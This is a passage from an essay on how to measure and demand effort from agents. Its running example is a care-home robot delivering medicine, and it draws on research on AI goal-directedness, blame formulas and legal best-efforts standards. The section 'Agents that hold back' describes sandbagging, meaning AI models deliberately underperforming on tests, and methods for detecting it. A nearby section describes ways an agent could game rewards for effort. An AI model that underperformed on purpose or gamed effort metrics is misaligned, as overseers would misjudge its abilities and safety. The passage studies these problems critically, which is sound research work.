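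Effort could also be measured by felt strain. In *What is the feeling of effort about?*, Bermúdez argues that bodily and mental actions involve the same feeling of effort, which represents the subjective costs of an action. On a related theory, the feeling grows with the value of whatever else one could be doing. A porter pushing a trolley up the ramp would then feel more strain if they could be at a party in the staff room instead. The feeling doesn't seem to come from the muscles. In experiments that used an epidural to block signals from the muscles, people still reported more effort as they exerted themselves more.

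Some philosophers define effort by this feeling of strain. Bermúdez and Massin describe an awkward case for them, in which Bob carries a heavy bag home and feels no strain for the first 90 seconds. On the simple version of the view, his effort starts only after those 90 seconds. A defender can reply that an action becomes an effort when someone carries on despite the feeling. But if robots feel nothing, no robot has ever made an effort on either version, even when climbing a steep ramp with a nearly empty battery. The care home can probably ignore this dispute, because its robots don't need to feel strain to get medicine to patients.

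### What onlookers can see

Onlookers rarely know an agent's budget or the probabilities it used, so they have to infer effort from its behaviour. People begin doing this in infancy. In *Unwilling Versus Unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants aged 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. Sometimes the adult didn't hand over the toy, either because she was unwilling (she teased the infant or played with the toy herself) or because she was unable (for example, she dropped it by accident). Infants of 9 months and older were more impatient with the unwilling adult, and reached for the toy or looked away more. The 6-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two cases apart.

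In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues found something similar in chimpanzees without any training. The chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when a human was unwilling rather than unable to give them food.

Neither the infant nor the chimpanzee gets anything in either case, so they must be reacting to how the person behaves. It is less clear how they interpret that behavior. An infant might dislike being teased without knowing what the adult is trying to do.

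Robots give onlookers less to go on. A robot that finds a cup too heavy may just stop with its hand around the cup. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed motions that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. The method works like this:

1. The robot carries out the task until its hand can go no further.
2. A program works out how the hand would have moved if the task had succeeded. For the cup, that is straight up.
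3. With the hand fixed in place, the program looks for a smooth motion in which the robot's elbow, shoulder and base imitate the missing movement of the hand.
4. The robot makes this motion quickly, returns at a moderate speed, and repeats the whole thing twice.

The robot with the heavy cup raises its elbow while its hand stays still. A robot facing a shelf that doesn't move brings its body towards the shelf. Kwon and colleagues chose the speeds and repetitions after two preliminary studies with 60 people each.

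In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup or turning a locked door handle. For each task, 12 people saw the new motion and 12 saw the robot repeat the action that had failed. Participants then ranked four possible goals. With the new motion, 95% picked the right one, compared with 60% for the repeated failures. They also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the true cause had an average rank of 1.98 with the new motion, compared with 3.02 for the repeated failures. People were also more willing to help the robot that used the new motion, and found it more trustworthy.

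The method covers only tasks in which the hand can't move far enough. It can't represent a failure to grasp or see something, and it would be no use to a robot that has gone to the wrong room, because that robot hasn't detected any error.

A robot's display of straining does not measure its effort. The robot raises its elbow after it has found that it can't lift the cup, and the motion doesn't lift the cup any higher. It could make the same display after one weak push at a door. The display is still useful in the care home, since a nurse who sees a robot straining towards a blocked door knows to open it.

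### Performance compared with ability

A pattern of choices is better evidence than a single failure, and researchers who study AI systems have tried to turn such patterns into a score. They usually call what they measure goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs towards it 80% of the time. They score the mouse as follows:

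1. For every success rate the mouse could have, take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its success rate.
2. Choose the one that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it gives a probability of 0.8 to running towards the cheese.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the mouse's actual moves: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
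4. Subtract the result for pure guessing, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that runs at random scores 0. But a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. The equal scores do make sense, though, because a mouse needs as much knowledge to avoid the cheese every time as to reach it.

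A worse fault in the score as a measure of effort is that a mouse with a poor sense of where the cheese is will also score low, however hard it tries. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes the definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems less worrying when the goal is an order from somebody else, because the care home already knows the goal and only has to find out how fully the robot uses its abilities to pursue it.

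Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure exactly that. Their formula is close to the mediation theory of effort:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random choice. A score above 1 means the testers misjudged its abilities.

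The hard part of measuring effort is finding out what an agent would achieve if it fully used its ability. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, typically off by about 10%. In a separate task, each model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers recorded its errors and ran 10,000 simulations of which blocks an agent with such errors would choose. They used the results to calculate how well the model could be expected to do in the tower task if it measured just as carefully. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances, or doing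 all of this together.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the tallest-tower task and the combined one. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified pair of towers when that was its whole task, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them.

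The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still performed well below what its abilities predicted. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

For the care-home robot, the formula's result depends heavily on what counts as performance. Suppose the robot can use all four options, and random performance is their average. If only delivery counts, random performance is about 0.61 and the best is 0.95. If costs count too, and a timely dose is worth 20 units, the options are worth 0, 11, 15 and 10, so random performance is 9 and the best is 15.

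| Option | Score if only delivery counts | Score if costs count too |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | −1.81 | −1.5 |
| Take the lift | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| Take the ramp | 0.85 | 1 |
| Call the nurse | 1 | 0.17 |

Calling the nurse scores perfectly by one standard and little better than random by the other. Bad luck, such as one blocked door, doesn't change these scores, because the formula uses expected performance. Everitt and colleagues note a similar issue. If developers trained a model to be brief or quick, it may skip a measurement to meet that goal rather than because it is slacking.

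The method has other limits. A model might do badly at the larger task because it can't work out how to combine its skills, although, judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach. The method also assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. A model that held back equally on both would appear to be making a full effort but to have less ability than it does. Everitt and colleagues couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because these often made up the environment's responses.

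Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way through grids with walls to a goal square. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and had more walls, as one would expect from limited ability. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model was distracted by a key even when there was no door to unlock. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

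The researchers then used probes, which read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the model's own map of the grid. The map was coarse, but the model's moves broadly agreed with it. A wrong move that fits a wrong map looks more like a mistake about the grid than a lack of effort. The care home would similarly want to distinguish a robot that goes to the wrong room because of bad information from one that has the right information but doesn't try to get there.

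### Agents that hold back

All these comparisons assume that the agent showed what it could do when tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*, and it could lead people to misjudge an AI system's safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a trial of ten methods for detecting it.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a way to detect deliberate failure that comes from clinical psychology. On a test with fixed options, someone who can't tell which answers are right will score at about chance. Someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On a test of a hundred questions with two options each, a person who guesses would get 30 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tests.

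A score far below chance is strong evidence of withheld effort, but a score near chance isn't good evidence of honest effort. The small language models in *Below-Chance Blindness* didn't score below chance even when the researchers had told them to underperform.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and the model's reasoning shows that the error was deliberate. This excludes honest mistakes but would miss deliberate errors that the reasoning doesn't reveal. Sandbagging may also increase with ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform when told to, though this doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

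A robot can raise its score on Everitt and colleagues' measure by holding back on the ability test. If a robot could deliver 90% of its doses but delivers only 60%, its score should be 0.67, assuming for simplicity that random performance is zero. If it also delivers only 60% when the staff test its abilities, its score rises to 1, and it appears to be doing its best.

### When effort earns the reward

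The problem gets worse if the robot's training or evaluation rewards effort, because the robot can satisfy each measure without trying harder to obey the rule. If the reward depends on energy spent, the robot can drive round the building before it takes the lift. If it depends on the share of charge used, the robot can let its battery run down in the afternoon. If it depends on choosing the best option the robot has considered, the robot can stop looking once it has found two routes, one worse than the other. If it depends on visible strain, the robot may only need to raise an elbow.

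The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the human version of this in *Trying to Try*. Someone who sets out to flip a switch plans how to get it flipped, but someone who sets out to "try to flip" it may want only a plan that *might* work, and almost any plan meets that standard. A person who wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket with the one dollar left over after lunch and tell himself that he used everything available. Yudkowsky writes that "any tiny resource that you care to put in will be what is 'available'." If the person wants proof that his plan was the best one, he can always think up a worse one to compare it with. Broersen's definition of an attempt has the same weakness if the agent draws up its own list of options.

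Yudkowsky accepts that no plan is certain to work, but he advises people to aim at the result anyway and give themselves no credit for trying, because only then will they really look for the plan with the best chance. This seems right, and it fits the earlier point that a robot with the goal of *having tried* will give up too soon. But an agent that cares only about the result can also push too hard. One reader, writing as a mechanical engineer, replied to *Trying to Try* that a machine should have a low limit on force, and should stop and signal a failure when it reaches that limit. Somebody can then oil the mechanism and try again, which would be impossible if the machine had broken it.

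The care home could reward deliveries instead of effort. On any one evening that would be unfair to a robot that took the ramp and met a blocked door. Over a hundred evenings, though, luck will typically shift a robot's total by only 3 to 5 doses, while the gap between always taking the ramp and always taking the lift is about 30, which a robot can't close by driving round the building first.

Staff can also use results to check the other measures. If the robot logs a 0.9 chance of success whenever it takes a certain route, about nine in ten of those journeys should succeed. If it logs 0.9 for the lift just to make taking the lift look like a serious attempt, its results will soon contradict its log. And if a robot delivers far more doses on its rounds than its ability test predicted, the staff have reason to distrust the test.

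Comparing average results takes time when the differences are small. Even after 400 evenings, a robot that always takes the ramp should have delivered about 360 doses and one that always calls the nurse about 380, and chance typically shifts each total by 4 to 6. The evenings also have to be comparable, or a robot in a wing where trolleys often block the ramp will seem to be trying less than the others. If the order is for an emergency drug that the home needs once in several years, there will be too few deliveries to average, so the staff can only judge the robot by what it knew and chose that evening.

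## How much effort is enough

A care home that can measure its robots' effort still has to decide how much effort to demand. Zimmerman left open how much extra burden excuses taking a less reliable option. A formula for blame can be used to answer this, but someone must first choose a number for how much a given burden excuses. Lawyers have long had to make a similar choice, usually without numbers, and their reasons for asking more of one party than of another can guide whoever picks the number.

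### A formula for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who devised the test for intention, also define an agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. They start by assuming that nobody is to blame for an outcome they had no chance of affecting. But someone who could have prevented a bad outcome isn't always to blame either. If Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for letting Tom die. So the definition also takes into account how much time, mental effort, distress or danger the better option would have involved.

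In the care home, the bad outcome is a missed dose, and the score for a robot's choice works like this:

1. Take one of the options the robot rejected, and work out how much less likely it would have made a missed dose. Call this δ. If it wouldn't have made a missed dose less likely, δ is 0.
2. Work out how much more the rejected option would have cost than the chosen one. If it wouldn't have cost more, the extra cost is 0.
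3. Choose a number N greater than the cost of every option, and multiply δ by (N − extra cost) ÷ N.
4. Do the same for every other rejected option, and keep the highest product.

A larger N brings the fraction in step 3 closer to 1, so the extra effort an alternative requires is less of an excuse. Suppose N is 10 and the robot took the lift. The ramp would have cut the chance of a missed dose from 0.4 to 0.1 for 2 more units of effort, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Calling the nurse would have cut it to 0.05 for 8 more units, which gives 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. The robot's score is the higher of these, 0.24.

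| Option taken | Score if N = 10 | Compared with | Score if N = 1000 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.63 | Ramp | 0.94 | Nurse |
| Take the lift | 0.24 | Ramp | 0.35 | Nurse |
| Take the ramp | 0.02 | Nurse | 0.05 | Nurse |
| Call the nurse | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When N is 1000, cost excuses almost nothing, so the formula compares the robot in the lift with one that called the nurse. The comparison changes from the ramp to the nurse when N passes 44.

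The calculation doesn't depend on what happens after the robot sets off. A robot that takes the lift scores 0.24 whether the lift works or breaks down. The robot that stays at its dock scores 0.63 even if a stranger brings the dose, so the score is best read as how much blame the robot would deserve if the dose were missed. To hold an agent morally responsible for an outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the agent caused it. They cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by what the agent had in mind, but also consider what the act caused when deciding on punishment.

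Each score also applies to only one outcome. In one of the paper's examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever can't help the first five, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull it is partly to blame for the sixth death but not for the other five. Similarly, if a robot sets out with doses for two rooms, one of which is locked for the night, and delivers neither, it can be to blame only for the dose missed in the unlocked room.

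If a timely dose is worth 20 units, the ramp is the best option overall, yet a robot that takes it still gets a blame score of 0.02. No choice of N can reduce this score to zero, because N has to be greater than 9 and the nurse costs only 6 more than the ramp. A care home that used the formula would have to ignore very small scores to avoid blaming a robot that did exactly what it ought to have done.

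The other problem is that the score doesn't depend on the value of the dose. A robot that takes the ramp can never score more than 0.05, whether it is carrying a vitamin pill or a drug that keeps the patient alive. In the second case, taking the ramp may have been seriously wrong. The home could let the stakes influence N, but that only changes how much a burden excuses the robot and still can't raise the score above 0.05. It would do better to multiply the score by the harm a missed dose would cause, much as Nagel suggests for negligent drivers.

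### Who sets N, and whose beliefs count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave N to whoever applies the formula. They admit that the choice is somewhat subjective and expect it to vary with the situation. In the dose case, a robot's supplier can't excuse much by picking a low N, because N has to be above 9. The score for taking the lift therefore always lies between about 0.23 and 0.35, and the four options always rank in the same order.

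The list of options is easier to manipulate. Suppose someone adds a fifth option, sending for an ambulance crew, with a 0.99 chance of success and a cost of 500. Nobody would do this for an ordinary dose. But N must now be above 500, so the score for taking the lift rises from 0.24 to about 0.34, although nothing about the lift, the ramp or the nurse has changed. Somebody accountable to the patients should therefore settle the list and N in advance, and leave out options that no sensible person would consider.

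Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the *extra* cost of the better option or its whole cost. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) begins with a 2011 case from Foshan, China, in which a van ran over a two-year-old girl and eighteen people walked past before somebody helped her. She later died. Cao and Naumov measure blame by the sacrifice it would have taken to prevent such an outcome. They imagine a passer-by who is about to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child, but would have to spend it on medical bills instead if he stopped to help. Helping costs him nothing extra, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's method cost gives him no excuse. Cao and Naumov think the whole 1,000 yuan is probably the better measure here, though they accept extra cost for cases such as cutting corners on safety.

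The wheelchair example looks like a problem only because it treats money as the only cost. If the father helps, his child goes without a wheelchair, and that is an extra cost of helping. Counting the whole cost, however, ignores waste. Suppose a robot uses up 2 units driving round the building before it takes the lift. Measured by extra cost, it has no excuse for not taking the ramp, which would have used no more in total, so its score rises from 0.24 to 0.3. Measured by whole cost, it scores 0.21, the same as a robot that went straight to the lift. The extra-cost result seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a similar safeguard for praise, which normally increases with the cost of what someone did. They count only the cost of the least costly option that would have worked at least as well, so a robot can't get more praise by taking a detour.

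The probabilities matter more than the costs. A man who drives after several beers may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may sincerely think a medicine is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning that it can kill people with a certain heart condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't want to excuse either, so they let whoever applies the formula use the probabilities the agent *should* have had. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) adds that the costs could be either the agent's own or society's, but that one has to say which.

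Suppose the robot's software wrongly lists the lift as working 99 times out of 100. By the software's figures, no other option has a better chance of success, so taking the lift scores 0. By the home's repair log, it scores 0.24. If the robot could have read the log and had reason to, 0.24 is the fair score. If it had no access to the log, whoever entered the wrong number is at fault.

Accurate beliefs can cause problems too. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake, where all the fish will die if ten or more people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. His own choice makes almost no difference, so each fisherman's blame score is close to 0, even though together they have emptied the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern propose scoring the group first, based on how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate.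 They then divide the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that gives each member the average amount they add to the group's score across every order in which the group could form. If the fishermen had no common language and could hardly have coordinated, there is little blame to divide.

### Promising a result or promising best efforts

UNIDROIT (2016), an institute that drafts model rules for private law, distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts in its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*. A distributor that promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has failed to achieve the specific result, however hard it worked. A duty of best efforts requires the effort that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. A distributor that promises only its best efforts to expand sales has no figure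 to reach, but it must advertise, visit customers and provide proper service.

After a failure, the first distributor has to show *force majeure*, roughly an event beyond its control that prevented it from performing. The second can describe the steps it took and compare them with those of a reasonable firm. "Best efforts" in this sense means what a reasonable firm would do, not the best that anyone could possibly do. A robot that takes the ramp while carrying an ordinary medicine has probably made its best efforts, even though calling the nurse would have given it a slightly better chance of success.

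One contract can contain both a duty to make an effort and a duty to achieve a result. A firm that repairs a machine may owe best efforts for the repair as a whole and a definite result for replacing certain parts. A care home could likewise require its robot to make a reasonable attempt at every delivery and to log without fail whether the dose arrived.

When a contract doesn't make clear whether it requires a result or only best efforts, UNIDROIT tells judges to look at several factors, including the wording. A builder who undertakes that work "will be completed" by 31 December has promised a result, while one who undertakes "to try to complete" it has not. An unusually high price or a penalty for failure also suggests a promised result. A high risk of failure suggests a duty of best efforts. If 22% of past satellite launches have failed, nobody expects the space agency to guarantee the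 next one, but a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June has to deliver it. A duty may also be only one of best efforts if its success depends partly on the other side, as when a company teaches a customer's engineers a new chemical process and can't guarantee that they will pay attention.

"Get a dose to room 12 by 18:00" sounds like a demand for a result. The risk of failure depends on the robot's options. If it has only the lift, which fails 40% of the time, it faces a greater risk than the space agency. If it can also use the ramp or ask a nurse, the risk is closer to that of delivering steel. But if the staff keep leaving trolleys on the ramp, they share control over whether the dose arrives, which is a reason to expect only best efforts from the robot.

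In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered how much a party must do to get round an obstacle. MUR had agreed to ship bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. US sanctions imposed on RTI's parent company in April 2018 were likely to delay the payments. MUR stopped the shipments under a clause that suspended its duties if an event couldn't be overcome by "reasonable endeavors" on its part. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any loss, but MUR refused. The arbitrators and a majority of the Court of Appeal thought that reasonable endeavours included accepting this offer. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that reasonable endeavours are endeavours to perform the contract as written, which in this case meant payment in dollars.

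Not all of the Court's reasons apply to a care home. It wanted businesses to be able to predict their legal position, and it held that nobody gives up a valuable contractual right without clear words. Suppose the robot finds a door blocked and another nurse offers to collect the dose from it there, but its order is to take the dose to the room. By analogy with MUR, the robot could refuse and still claim to have made reasonable endeavours. That would be a bad rule for a care home, because the robot has no right of its own to protect and the patient wants his medicine.

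The Court's test of causation is more useful. A party that relies on such a clause has to show that reasonable endeavours would not have avoided the failure. Suppose the lift breaks down with the robot inside, and a trolley turns out to have blocked the ramp all evening. The blame formula still gives the robot 0.24. The causal test may excuse it, because the route it should have taken would have failed too, but would not if the ramp had been clear. Judging a choice in advance can therefore give a different answer from explaining a failure afterwards, even when both use the word "reasonable".

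### Care, diligence and the best extent possible

A driver has promised nothing to the pedestrians he passes, so the law must set the standard. Negligence law requires him to take reasonable care not to injure them. As Gardner explains, this standard is impersonal. It is the same for people who are clumsy or easily distracted, so some will fall short however hard they try. After an accident, a driver has to show that he took as much care as the law demands of anyone who drives, not just that he did his best.

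Some lawyers conclude that reasonable care isn't a matter of trying. They point out that someone's best efforts may not be enough, and that someone might keep the risk low without trying to. Gardner replies that if someone's best isn't enough, the law requires him to try harder than he can. He answers the second point by saying that nobody can take care to avoid something without trying to avoid it. The first reply seems right. The second depends heavily on the phrase "take care". If a man poses little danger only because his car won't go above 20 mph, it is hard to see what more the law would require of him.

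Reasonable care also has limits. The law doesn't require care that no longer helps, such as choosing each step over Gardner's hot coals, or useful precautions that would be too difficult or expensive. Calling the nurse for a vitamin pill would help, but it goes beyond what is reasonable.

International law has a more flexible standard. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Participating governments disagreed about whether the Paris Agreement creates duties of conduct or duties of result. The Court calls the distinction useful but not watertight, since some duties have features of both, and denies that either kind is automatically more onerous. UNIDROIT describes a duty of result as the heavier one, but it is comparing two promises about the same task. Across different tasks the Court is clearly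 right, since guaranteeing a log entry every evening is much easier than doing everything one can to deliver a dose when the lift is broken.

The Court describes due diligence as using "all the means at [their] disposal". Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, similarly writes that states must do their utmost. Read literally, this standard has a very large N, and the robot would have to call the nurse every evening. The detailed requirements are milder. According to *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, states must make best efforts to achieve the climate targets they set themselves, with measures "reasonably capable" of achieving them, but they don't have to guarantee success. These measures may include laws, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, plus enough vigilance to keep the system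 working.

A state that misses its target therefore has to show, beyond good intentions, that it took measures that could reasonably have been expected to succeed and that it monitored them. A robot that chose a good route but then sat in a stationary lift for half an hour without noticing would also fail this requirement of vigilance.

The European Union's AI Act uses another phrase in its rule on data for training and testing high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's online text of the rule, *Article 10*, requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. The phrase seems to soften only the demands about errors and completeness. So a developer can find an error in its data without having broken the rule, but it must be able to show that it couldn't have done better. A quick look at the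 data wouldn't be enough, because the article also requires developers to identify gaps and shortcomings and work out how to deal with them.

"Possible" is stricter than "reasonable", because almost any data set could be a little cleaner if someone spent another year on it. The Act's purpose helps somewhat in deciding when to stop. The recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* links good data to systems that work safely and don't discriminate. If a care-home robot learns from labelled pictures, making sure no stairwell is labelled as a corridor matters more than naming every chair correctly.

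### What raises or lowers the standard

These standards treat ability differently. UNIDROIT expects more from a specialist firm than from a less sophisticated one, negligence law makes no allowance for a clumsy driver, and states' duties under the climate treaties can vary with their means. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the Court tied due diligence to each state's responsibilities and capabilities.

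A good explanation for holding bad drivers to the usual standard but asking less of poor countries is that a driver can stop driving, while a country can't opt out of having a climate policy. There is little reason to lower the standard for an agent that could leave the task to someone better. A robot with a weak battery shouldn't get credit for a feeble attempt when a stronger robot is free at the next dock. If it is the only robot in the building, it makes more sense to judge it by what it did with the power it had.

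High stakes raise the standard even when nobody is sure how high they are. The Court's opinion quotes a principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The dose case shows why this is sensible. Suppose the label is smudged, and the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug is vital and worth 2,000 units, and a 90% chance that it is ordinary and worth 20. On average the dose is worth 218 units. Calling the nurse is the best option when the dose is worth more than 120, so the robot should call her even though the drug is probably ordinary.

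It also matters who bears the burden of the effort. Bob doesn't have to die for Tom. Brudner, whose attack on strict liability Gardner rejects, thought the law shouldn't make anyone take so much care of others that he counts for nothing himself. This limit protects people, but it is much less clear that it protects the care home's robot. A porter could reasonably refuse to carry a dose down a smoke-filled corridor. The home might well send the robot, and if the smoke ruined it, its owner would bear the loss. The nurse's time is different, because other patients wait while she brings the dose to room 12. So a robot may have to use more of its own resources than a person would, without having any greater claim on other people's.

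Promises matter partly because people plan around them. If the supplier told the home that the robot will deliver every dose by 18:00, the home may have reduced the number of porters on the evening shift. Had the supplier promised only that the robot would try, the home would have known not to. But the patient wasn't a party to this arrangement. He can't get a lower price in return for the risk, and he may not be able to get the medicine himself.

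Gardner's account of strict liability suggests how to protect him. Strict liability can seem unfair, because people can't be sure in advance that they will avoid it. One answer is to impose it only on people who take up an especially dangerous activity, such as blasting, since they have fair warning and can avoid the liability by giving up the activity. Delivering pills is much less dangerous than blasting, but the home did choose to use robots and can go back to using porters. It could therefore owe the patient a result while the robot owes only a reasonable attempt. The home would then have breached its duty on the evening of the blocked door, even though the robot met its own.

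### The robot that didn't charge

Suppose the nurse is off duty. The robot had no work that afternoon and a charger was free, but it didn't plug itself in. By 17:30 it has 2 units of charge left. The ramp needs 3, so the robot takes the lift, gets held up behind a trolley and runs out of power. It made the best attempt it could at 17:30, and if the formula covers only the choice it made then, the robot's score is 0.

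Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's lazy doctor is in a similar position, but their solution for him doesn't work here. They judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. The robot's beliefs at 17:30 are all correct, including the belief that its battery is nearly flat. It doesn't have enough charge to get up the ramp, and better beliefs wouldn't change that.

One could instead compare the robot's evening choice with the options it *should* have had. Those include the ramp, so the robot would score 0.24, the same as if it had taken the lift with a full battery. Or one could score what it did in the afternoon. Suppose charging costs 1 unit, an order comes every evening, and N is still 10. Charging and then taking the ramp would have cut the chance of a missed dose by 0.3 and cost 3 more units, so not charging scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

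The second method seems better because it accounts for what the robot could foresee. If an order comes only every other evening, charging reduces the chance of a missed dose by 0.15 and takes 2 more units on average, so the score falls to 0.12. If the home had never before sent an evening order, the score would be about 0. Comparing the robot with one that had a full battery gives 0.24 in all these cases, even when there was no reason to charge.

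The legal standards mostly lead to the same conclusion. UNIDROIT's standard is what a reasonable person would do "in the same circumstances". The circumstances it lists for the distributor are things like the product, the market and the competition, which counts against a robot's argument that its own circumstances included a flat battery. If a distributor ignored its customers until December and then worked very hard in the last week, nobody would accept that it had made its best efforts over the year. On the Supreme Court's causal test, the robot would have to show that reasonable endeavours couldn't have avoided the failure. Charging might well have avoided it, if charging counts as one of those endeavours.

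Whether the robot's failure to charge its battery counts against its attempt depends on when the duty began. If the robot has a standing order to bring a dose every evening, keeping its battery charged is part of carrying out that order. Its attempt then began in the afternoon, when it failed to charge, and nothing it did at 17:30 could make the whole attempt sufficient. If the order came without warning at 17:30, the attempt began then and may have been good enough, though the robot may still have broken a separate rule about staying charged.

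Even under the standing order, the robot shouldn't give up at 17:30. The patient still has a 0.6 chance of getting his dose if the robot takes the lift, and no chance if it stays at its dock. It should also report the low battery before it leaves, so that someone has half an hour to find another way. If one mistake made every later effort worthless under the rule, the robot would have no reason to take the lift or report the battery.

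Others may share the blame for the robot's neglect. Suppose a technician could have plugged the robot in just as easily. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's method, the two together would have a blame score of 0.21, and the Shapley value would assign each about 0.1. The split would be the same if charging had required both of them, say because the technician had to unlock the charger first. If the home bought only two chargers for ten robots, whoever approved the purchase probably deserves much of the blame.

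## How to judge partial compliance

In most of the cases so far, the robot either delivered its dose in time or didn't. But the dose can also arrive at 18:10, or nine doses out of ten can arrive by 18:00. A robot can meet a rule in part in at least four ways:

| How the robot falls short | Example | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|
| It meets some of several requirements | It brings nine doses of ten | 9 out of 10 |
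| It narrowly misses a point on a scale | It brings the dose at 18:10 | 10 minutes |
| It complies part of the time | It enters a private room for one minute in a ten-hour day | 1 minute in 600 |
| It complies with some probability | It takes the ramp | 0.9 |

The probability of success measures how good the robot's choice was, not the result. A robot that takes the ramp has a 0.9 chance of delivering the dose by 18:00, but it hasn't complied to a degree of 0.9, because the dose either arrives by then or doesn't. Suppose one robot is certain to deliver nine of ten doses, and another has a 0.9 chance of delivering all ten and otherwise delivers none. Both deliver nine on average, but the first always leaves one patient without medicine, while the second usually leaves nobody without it and occasionally leaves ten. A probability of success is a degree of compliance only if the rule itself requires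 a certain probability. If the home requires at least a 0.8 chance of success, a robot that takes the lift, which has a 0.6 chance, misses the standard by 0.2.

### Partly met and still broken

A robot that brings nine doses when ordered to bring ten has violated the order, even though it has partly complied. Partial compliance isn't a kind of compliance, just as a half-built house isn't a kind of house. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores self-driving cars this way. A score of 0 means that the car satisfied the rule, and any score above 0 means that it violated the rule, with higher scores for worse violations.

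It is often hard to say whether an order is one rule or several. Suppose two robots are each told to bring ten doses every evening for 100 evenings. The first brings nine every evening, and the second brings all ten on 90 evenings and none on the other ten. Each delivers 900 of the 1,000 doses. If the home counts doses, both robots comply 90% of the time. If it counts orders, the second still complies 90% of the time, but the first never does. The right count depends on what the doses are for. If they are for ten patients, it makes sense to treat each evening's order as ten orders, nine of which the first robot carried out in full. If they are ten vials for a single treatment that needs all of them, there is one order, and nine vials may be no more useful than none.

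Rules also differ in whether compliance and violation come in degrees. A robot told to "deliver by 18:00" complies equally at 17:30 and 17:59, but it can miss the deadline by a little or a lot. "Keep the noise down" is a matter of degree throughout, so someone has to choose a cut-off before anyone can call a noisy robot a violator. A rule to keep a birthday party secret from a resident has hardly any degrees, because once she knows about the party, it makes little difference whether the robot told her in one sentence or ten.

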